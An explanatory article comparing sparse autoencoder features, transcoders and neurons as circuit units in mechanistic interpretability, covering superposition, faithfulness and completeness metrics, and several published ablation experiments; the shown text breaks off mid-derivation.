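# Are sparse autoencoder features better circuit units than neurons or attention heads?

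## Circuits, their units, and what would make one unit better

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of this work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal units, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". A unit, or node, is the smallest part that a circuit may include or leave out. Researchers have built circuits from attention heads, from individual neurons, and from features, which a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder learns from the model's activations. From about 2023 much of the field preferred features because it considered neurons too muddled to interpret. In 2026 several groups reopened the question of whether features are better units.

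### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, also called a feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the whole arrangement in terms of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and writes to. At layer $i$,

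$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $r$ is the residual stream at one token position, $a$ is the output of the attention block and $m$ is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that might come next. Because every block adds to the stream and never overwrites it, a researcher can treat each block's output as a separate contribution, and can take one out to see what changes.

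An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's and adds its result independently of the other heads. Heads often work in subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions, which are small compared with the whole stream but still large enough for one head to carry several kinds of information.

An MLP block works on one token position at a time. One or more matrices project the residual stream up to a larger set of hidden values, a nonlinear function acts on these, and a final matrix projects the result back down. The hidden values after the nonlinearity are the MLP activations, $h$. The vector that comes out of the down projection is the MLP output, $m$. Leaving out any constant term,

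$$m = W_{\text{down}}\,h = \sum_j h_j\, w_j .$$

Each hidden neuron $j$ thus adds its activation times one fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this description in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to treat neurons as units in their own right.

Papers disagree about which of these numbers to call "neurons". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the hidden units, measured after the nonlinearity. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including those of the MLP output. The difference is large in practice. The nonlinearity gives the hidden units a special status, whereas a coordinate of the MLP output mixes contributions from every active hidden unit in the block and has no particular reason to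 correspond to anything. A comparison in which "neurons" do worse than features may have tested only output coordinates.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons can be hard to interpret because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and described one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Finding such a neuron in a circuit does not show which of its roles the task depends on.

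The leading explanation has been superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in Korean. Because the directions overlap slightly, they interfere, and one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. If features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, two are seldom active at once, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the interference.

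*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small networks that compress a vector $x$ of synthetic features through a narrow layer and are trained to reconstruct it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and dense data, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, networks of this kind began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, but a purely linear version never did.

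Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network might have no more features than neurons and still represent them along directions that don't align with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues show another way this can happen. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in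 superposition.

Researchers now dispute how well the hypothesis describes real language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, which came from an image model. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as one concept, as both Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues concede. Linsefors (2026), in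 *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, learned features are more useful in some parts of a model than in others.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the meaningful directions are not the neurons' own, one response is to learn them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In the baseline version, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates into $M$ feature activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

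$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

A decoder then reconstructs the vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, sums the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each direction $d_i$ must have length 1, or training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match.

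A feature, or latent, is one entry of this dictionary, consisting of a direction $d_i$ and the encoder's rule for when it is active. The loss has no term for human concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives several odd properties of learned features from the training objective alone, so an odd feature may be a product of the objective rather than a discovery about the model.

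The reconstruction is also never perfect, and the part it misses is called the error term, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Anyone who builds a circuit from features has to choose between keeping the error terms, which nobody can interpret, and dropping them, which damages the model.

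The sparsity penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature should have activation 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the SAE reports half the true strength. Later designs try to get sparsity without this cost:

- Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to determine which features are active and another to estimate how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the former.
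- TopK SAEs, the subject of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keep the $k$ largest encoder values and set the rest to zero, which makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, pass an encoder value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and zero it otherwise, with a penalty on the number of active features.

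A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. An SAE feature before an MLP block affects one after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link changes with every input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer is its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product is the same for all inputs. A cross-layer transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLP blocks jointly.

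### How the choice of unit changes the count

Suppose a model marks a plural subject with an activation of size 2 along some direction in the space of one block's neurons. If that direction is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ across four neurons, each has an activation of 1. A circuit built from neurons needs all four, and if later layers respond linearly, keeping only one preserves a quarter of the effect. A circuit built from dictionary features needs only one feature, provided the dictionary has learned the direction. If the direction is instead $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the circuit needs one neuron or one feature, so using the dictionary doesn't make it smaller. A circuit can even need fewer neurons than features. If one neuron responds to plural nouns in general and the dictionary has separate features for plural people, animals and tools, a circuit for prompts that cover all three needs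 one neuron or three features.

Real models appear to contain both arrangements. Dunefsky and colleagues note that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both line up closely with a single neuron. These features account for around half of all feature activations in late layers and a much smaller share in early layers. How much a dictionary reduces the number of units in a circuit therefore probably depends on the layer as well as the model.

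Unit counts are also hard to compare across papers, because units differ in size and papers count them differently. An attention head can write in dozens of dimensions and an SAE error term in every dimension of the activation, yet each may count as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error terms cannot be fairly compared with neurons for this reason, and report their results with and without error terms. Papers also differ in whether they count a unit separately at each token position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same neuron at two positions as two nodes.

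### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate part of the model by replacing a unit's activation with another value and seeing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Using the average, called mean ablation, removes information specific to the prompt and keeps what all prompts of the task share.

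The test also needs a number for how well the model does the task. For subject-verb agreement that is usually the logit difference, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ for its value with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for its value with the circuit itself ablated. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both use these two ratios:

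$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is left, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, so its ideal value is 0, despite the name.

Take a model with a logit difference of 4.0. With everything ablated the difference is 0.5, with the circuit alone it is 3.3, and with the circuit removed it is 0.9. Then

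$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.80, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} \approx 0.11 .$$

If every unit contributed independently, the two scores would add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.91, because some of the model's performance depends on the circuit and the rest of the model together, and ablating either one destroys it. Redundancy can push the sum above 1. A circuit might score 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.50 on completeness because other units can produce half the performance without it, and a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would miss them. Faithfulness itself can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out units that push the model away from the correct answer. If the circuit alone gave a logit difference of 4.5, for example, it would score about 1.14 despite omitting part of what the model does.

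### Attribution scores

Ablation can check a circuit, but somebody has to propose one first. Ablating each unit separately would take a run of the model per unit, which is too slow when there are hundreds of thousands. The usual shortcut is an attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much each unit matters. Pair the prompt "The parents" with the counterfactual prompt "The parent", and let $u$ be the activation of some unit. Then

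$$\text{attribution}(u) \approx (u_{\text{counterfactual}} - u_{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial u} .$$

If a neuron's activation is 1.5 on the original and 0.3 on the counterfactual, and its gradient is 0.5, its score is $-0.6$. Replacing its original activation with the counterfactual one should therefore lower the logit difference by about 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every unit. The researcher ranks the units by the size of their scores, keeps the top $k$, ablates the rest and measures faithfulness. Repeating this for many values of $k$ produces a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and researchers usually compare kinds of unit by comparing these curves.

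The estimate is a linear approximation of a unit's effect, and for some units it is badly off. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, which is one reason for refinements such as integrated gradients and RelP. Also, because units interact, the $k$ units with the highest individual scores are not necessarily the best set of $k$.

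Attribution can also affect the comparison between neurons and features, because a concept shared by many neurons has its score divided among them. Suppose the activation of the earlier plural direction, which has equal weight on four neurons, drops from 2 to 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient along it is 0.5. As a single feature, it has a score of 1.0 in magnitude. Each of the four neurons changes by 1 and has a gradient of 0.25, so each scores 0.25, and an unrelated neuron with a score of 0.4 would enter the circuit before any of them. The shared concept therefore takes more units to represent and enters the ranking later, where small errors in the scores can more easily push it out of the circuit. A poor attribution method may hurt neurons more than features, and readers could not tell from the resulting curve whether the units or the scores were at fault.

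### Three senses of "better"

One unit can be better than another because it gives smaller circuits, more faithful circuits, or parts that people can understand more easily.

Comparing circuits by size is useful only at a fixed level of faithfulness, because the smallest possible circuit is an empty one. For a person who has to read the circuit, the number of units matters, not their share of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These are neurons for predicting text in general, and a circuit for a single task can be far smaller.

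Interpretability has no formula, unlike faithfulness, which is defined above and has completeness as its companion measure. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate units, while other researchers test whether a written description of a unit predicts when it fires. Units are usually assessed one at a time in such tests, but a circuit of 1,000 individually clear units may still be too complex for anyone to understand.

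A circuit can be small, faithful to the model or readable without being all three. If each whole attention or MLP block is one unit, a circuit can be tiny and faithful but explain almost nothing. Dictionary features may be more readable than whole blocks, but they reconstruct the model's activations with some error, which can make the circuit less faithful. Neurons are the model's own parts, so they introduce no such error, but some can't be described briefly.

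Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that neurons are better units for preserving what a model predicts, while transcoder features are better for finding where it represents a specific phrase. They replaced the MLP computation in Gemma 3 4B either with transcoders or with only the most active neurons. The neurons alone did badly. After the researchers trained a linear correction on the neurons' combined output, the neuron version matched the original model's next-token predictions more closely than the transcoders did, even though the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better. The researchers also searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neurons of dense models in almost none.

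## First ablation tests: sparse feature circuits against neuron circuits

In March 2024, Marks and colleagues built one set of circuits from SAE features and another from neurons for the same grammatical task, and found that the feature circuits were many times smaller. They first tested only Pythia-70M, then added Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model from Google, for the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Later researchers reused their benchmark to compare units, and two studies of transcoders used different tests and also found that neurons fell short.

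### The subject-verb agreement benchmark

English verbs agree in number with their subjects, even when another noun comes between them. Marks and colleagues adapted a dataset by Matthew Finlayson and others to test whether a model follows this rule in four kinds of unfinished sentence. The model has to give the correct form of the next verb a higher probability than the incorrect form.

| Structure | Unfinished sentence | Right form | Wrong form |
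|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In all but the simple sentences, the model has to match the verb to the correct one of two nouns. The verb after "The athlete that the managers like" should agree with "athlete", although "managers" is nearer.

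Each prompt is paired with one that differs only in the subject's number. This one's partner is "The athletes that the managers like". A unit that responds to athletes in general has the same activation on both prompts, so its attribution score is zero. The scores therefore identify units that represent the subject's number. Arora and colleagues reused the benchmark and its procedure, finding a circuit on 300 pairs and testing it on 40 others.

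The metric is the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other. This equals the logit difference, because the normalising constant $Z$ that turns logits $z$ into probabilities cancels:

$$\log P(\text{does}) - \log P(\text{do}) = (z_{\text{does}} - \log Z) - (z_{\text{do}} - \log Z) = z_{\text{does}} - z_{\text{do}} .$$

### How features become nodes

Marks and colleagues used SAEs for the attention, MLP and residual stream activations in every layer. For Pythia-70M, they trained their own SAEs, including one for the token embeddings, each with 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. For Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs with 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, an open-source collection.

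The method starts by rewriting each activation $x$ as $\hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$, its reconstruction plus the error term. The model's output stays the same, but every feature activation and error term is now a separate variable that a researcher can score or change. The researchers hold $\varepsilon$ constant when they calculate the features' gradients. If the program recomputed $\varepsilon$ as $x - \hat{x}$, any increase in a feature's contribution would lower $\varepsilon$ by the same amount, leaving $x$ unchanged, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

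Each node then gets a score that estimates how the metric would change if the node took its value from the partner prompt. Instead of one gradient, the researchers average ten along the path between the two values, a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{score}(a) = (a_{\text{partner}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\alpha} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{\alpha\, a_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{partner}}}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9\} .$$

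Suppose the metric depends on a unit's activation $a$ through $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, and $a$ is 1.5 on the original prompt and 0 on the partner. Replacing the original value with the partner's lowers the metric by 0.5. The gradient at the original value is 1, so a single-gradient estimate would be $-1.5$, three times the true change. Only three of the ten points on the path lie above 1, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate using it is $-0.45$.

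An error term is a vector, and the dot product in the formula sums the effects of all its coordinates into one score, so the circuit includes or excludes the whole term as a single node. Pythia-70M has six layers with three SAEs each, plus the embedding SAE, which makes 19 possible error nodes at every token position.

Finally, the researchers average each node's score over the prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average score has an absolute value above a threshold. They score and filter the connections between nodes in a similar way. Lowering the node threshold gives larger circuits, so they vary it to plot faithfulness against circuit size. They build the neuron circuits by the same procedure, with neurons in place of features. These circuits have no error nodes because using neurons leaves no reconstruction error.

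### Results for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value at that token position. They evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit because early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. The results below are averages over the four structures.

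| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Feature-circuit nodes to ablate to eliminate performance | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

Measured by faithfulness, the neuron circuits were around 15 times larger than the feature circuits in Pythia-70M and 100 times larger in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison can't show whether features help more as models grow, because the two models also had different kinds of SAE, trained by different groups, which may have differed in quality.

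The feature counts include error nodes, which are much larger units than neurons and can inflate the faithfulness result, so the researchers also plotted circuits without them. Removing the residual stream's error nodes badly disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit could be, however many features it included. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. The circuits behind the 100- and 500-node figures are therefore partly unreadable, and what their error nodes carry depends as much on the dictionary as on the task.

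This objection applies less to the completeness result. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance even when every error term stayed in place, so the error terms alone were not enough for the task. This is good evidence that the model's choice of verb depends on directions the SAEs had found.

The circuits that the researchers could read by hand captured a much smaller share of the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, they annotated a Pythia-70M circuit of 86 nodes and a Gemma-2-2B circuit of 223 nodes, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Both circuits had two pathways. In one, some features detected the subject's number and others promoted matching verb forms. In the other, features that detected clause or phrase boundaries helped move the number information to the end of the relative clause. Gemma-2-2B also had features that stayed active throughout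 a noun phrase and tracked the number of its main noun.

The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared more than 85% of their features in both models. This overlap suggests that the models handle the two constructions in much the same way, which is the kind of finding researchers hope to get from a circuit. But four fifths of the performance came from parts that no one had labelled.

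### What counted as a neuron

The neurons in this comparison were the coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs decomposed. In Pythia-70M, those vectors were the attention output after its final projection, the MLP output and the residual stream at the end of each layer. The Gemma Scope SAEs differed slightly in that they decomposed the attention activations just before that projection and the MLP output after a normalisation step. Marks and colleagues did not test the hidden MLP neurons in either model.

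An SAE's features are an alternative to the coordinates of the vector it was trained on, so comparing the two shows what the SAE adds. The comparison is a poor test of neurons in general, though, because if the direction that encodes plurals is spread over most of these coordinates, the circuit will be large regardless of what the hidden neurons do. The neuron circuits also pooled coordinates from all three kinds of activation, so the totals of 1,500 and 50,000 do not show where in the model the large counts came from.

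### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A circuit could also be better because it is more useful. Marks and colleagues tested usefulness with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person reads a classifier's circuit and deletes the parts that look irrelevant to the task.

The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could do equally well by learning gender. The researchers then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, the ideal classifier gets every profession right, and its predictions match gender at the chance rate of 50%.

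They trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations, found a feature circuit for it, and interpreted each feature from the texts that activated it and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant to profession in Pythia-70M, and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. They set these features to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the linear classifier on the original biased data.

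They had planned to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Instead, they used the labels of the balanced set to find the 55 or 43 neurons most responsible for gender predictions, and ablated those. They call this a "skyline" because it uses information unavailable to SHIFT, and they made a matching one for features.

The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

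| | Pythia-70M: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
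| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three percentage points of a classifier trained on balanced data on every measure in both models. Deleting the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Deleting the neurons helped somewhat in Pythia-70M but made the classifier worse in Gemma-2-2B.

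The researchers explain this result by saying that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession. That is plausible, but the design also favours features because it removes only as many neurons as features. If gender lies along a direction with weight on hundreds of coordinates, deleting 43 of them leaves most of it intact. A fairer test would delete neurons until gender accuracy fell to chance and then compare profession accuracy. As in the agreement experiment, these neurons were not the hidden MLP neurons.

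The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration that people can act on what they read in a feature circuit. The human choices did about as well as the choices made with labels, and in Pythia-70M they did better for the worst group. However, some features in Gemma-2-2B were active mainly on the token that marks the beginning of a text. These could have large effects that nobody could interpret, so the researchers excluded them. A classifier without SAEs also did well. Given only how similar each biography was to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", it reached 86.7% for the worst group in Gemma-2-2B, which is far above SHIFT before retraining but below SHIFT after retraining.

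### One MLP block in GPT-2 Small

Dunefsky and colleagues made a much narrower comparison in June 2024, using a transcoder for a single MLP block. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. They found that the MLP block in layer 10 was important for this task and examined its neurons.

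Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on all 100 prompts of this form, with years from 1700 to 1799. They ranked the block's neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts, and did the same for the features of a transcoder trained on the block. Then, for each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept the top $k$ units, set the others to zero and measured the model's preference for later years over earlier ones.

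With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. A handful of its features recovered most of the original performance, and reaching the same level took many more neurons. The most variable features also had a simple interpretation. Each fires on a certain range of years and makes the years after that range more likely.

The transcoder's performance dropped sharply at the 24th feature. That feature varied a lot across prompts, but it raised the scores of all two-digit endings about equally, so it didn't help choose among them. Even when the researchers plotted the curve again without this "bad feature", the transcoder never reached the performance of the original model, whereas the full set of neurons does so by definition.

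The episode shows a weakness in ranking units by variance. A unit can vary for reasons unrelated to the task, so the ranking may have misplaced useful neurons as it did this feature. Setting the remaining units to zero may also have hurt the neuron circuits more than the feature circuits. A transcoder with all its features at zero still outputs a learned constant, $b_{\text{dec}}$, that can stand in for part of the block's typical output. Training also pushes most of its features to zero on any given input, so zero is a normal value for them. Many neurons are weakly active nearly all the time, and zeroing thousands of them at once removes background activity that the rest of the model depends on.

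### Cross-layer transcoders against thresholded neurons

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the comparison to every MLP block of an 18-layer language model. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{(\ell')} .$$

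They compared these with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, and with the model's neurons. Using all the neurons would reproduce the model exactly but would not be sparse, so they set every neuron whose activation fell below a chosen threshold to zero. Raising the threshold leaves fewer active neurons and, in their experience, more interpretable ones, but it also destroys more of the computation.

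Ameisen and colleagues measured how accurately each set of units reconstructed the MLP outputs, how many units were active per token, and how interpretable the units were on two scores assigned by a language model. Cross-layer transcoders did best on all the measures. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons across the range of thresholds the researchers tried. The largest cross-layer transcoder for this model, with 10 million features, had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with an average of 88 features active per token.

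They also replaced all the MLP blocks at once and checked whether the resulting model still favoured the same next token. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, it did so on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or easily. For a fair comparison, they marked the threshold at which neurons were roughly as interpretable as features. They could then compare how much of the model's behaviour each kind of unit preserves at a similar level of interpretability, which is more useful than comparing how many units each needs.

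The neuron baseline had several handicaps, however. A neuron adds $h_j w_j$ to the residual stream, so its contribution depends on the length of its output vector $w_j$ as well as on its activation. A neuron with activation 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 contributes twice as much as one with activation 1 and a vector of length 1, yet a threshold of 0.8 removes the first and keeps the second. The transcoders' sparsity penalty accounts for output length. Any threshold above zero also discards every negative activation, and Tigges and colleagues later found, in a different model, that strongly negative activations matter too. The transcoders had also been trained to reconstruct the MLP outputs from few units, while nothing compensated for the neurons that the threshold removed. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's later results, a trained linear correction turned the neuron version from the worse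 replacement into the better one, which suggests how much such compensation could matter.

Ameisen and colleagues used the same three kinds of unit to build attribution graphs, which trace how the tokens of one prompt lead to one output through the active units. In these graphs, the main advantage of cross-layer features was shorter paths. For a prompt asking the model to complete an analogy about capital cities, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. Per-layer units show each repetition as a separate step, but a single cross-layer feature can represent them all.

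A shorter path is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph could not show. If the model itself works that way, the cross-layer graph is simpler because it leaves out part of the computation. The researchers tested for such mismatches by perturbing the model and its transcoder-based substitute in the same way. Their responses were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences compounded over further layers. Neurons avoid this problem because they are parts of the model.

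Ameisen and colleagues also found that one concept often corresponded to several features with similar roles, which they merged by hand into "supernodes" to make their attribution graphs readable. In a graph for completing an acronym, six features together promoted a "D" in the right position. A person reading a neuron circuit could group neurons in the same way, so a raw count of neurons may overstate how hard the circuit is to understand. The researchers themselves expected attribution graphs made from raw neurons to yield plenty of insights.

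### Template prompts and the choice of neurons

The agreement and greater-than experiments each used prompts that differ little from one another. In the agreement test, mean ablation keeps what the prompts share, such as the third word being "that", so the circuit has to supply only what varies, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. This suits dictionary features particularly well, since a single feature for plural subjects could carry most of that information. A task that depends on many facts about the text might need many features, and the ratio of neurons to features could be quite different.

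Marks and colleagues went beyond templates in one experiment. They grouped Pythia-70M's predictions on ordinary text into thousands of clusters and found a feature circuit for each. Some of these circuits were informative. For example, they showed that the model predicts "to" by two separate mechanisms, one that responds to words that "to" can follow directly, such as "excited", and another that responds to the object in phrases such as "asked us". But the experiment included no neuron circuits for the clusters, so it can't show whether neurons would have revealed the same mechanisms.

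The choice of neurons is a larger weakness in these comparisons. Marks and colleagues selected units by their estimated effect on the task, but from vectors whose coordinates have no special role. Dunefsky and colleagues worked inside a single MLP block and ranked its neurons by variance. Ameisen and colleagues covered every layer but selected neurons by activation alone. None of them tested a circuit of hidden MLP neurons from all layers, chosen by their effect on the output. Arora and colleagues ran that test on the agreement benchmark in 2026, and most of the advantage of features disappeared.

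## The same tests with a stronger neuron baseline

In a 2026 ICML paper, Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb agreement test with two changes. They replaced integrated gradients with another attribution method, RelP, and built circuits from the hidden neurons inside the MLP blocks instead of coordinates of the blocks' output vectors, which Marks and colleagues had used. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's performance, and the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from SAE features of the MLP outputs.

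### One circuit for each kind of unit

Arora and colleagues compared seven kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 14,336 hidden neurons in each MLP block. Four were neurons in the loose sense: the hidden MLP activations, and the coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The other three were SAE features for those last three vectors. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, an open collection, and each had eight times as many features as its vector has coordinates.

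Arora and colleagues built a separate circuit for each kind of unit instead of pooling them as Marks and colleagues had, so the results show where in the model neurons do well or badly. To test a circuit of hidden neurons, they set the other hidden neurons to their average values and let the rest of the model run as usual. They kept the earlier rule that an SAE circuit may include error terms, each counted as one node. This rule helps the SAEs.

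### Why hidden neurons give smaller circuits than output coordinates

The first test changed only the units and kept integrated gradients. At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This closed much of the gap with SAE features, whose circuits were still somewhat smaller.

Their explanation is that the hidden activations have a privileged basis, a term from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. A basis is a set of axes for describing a vector. It is privileged if the architecture gives the network a reason to line up its features with those axes. The MLP output has no such reason, because later layers read it through matrix multiplications. Suppose someone rotates the output vector $m$ with a rotation matrix $R$ and adjusts the matrix that reads it to compensate:

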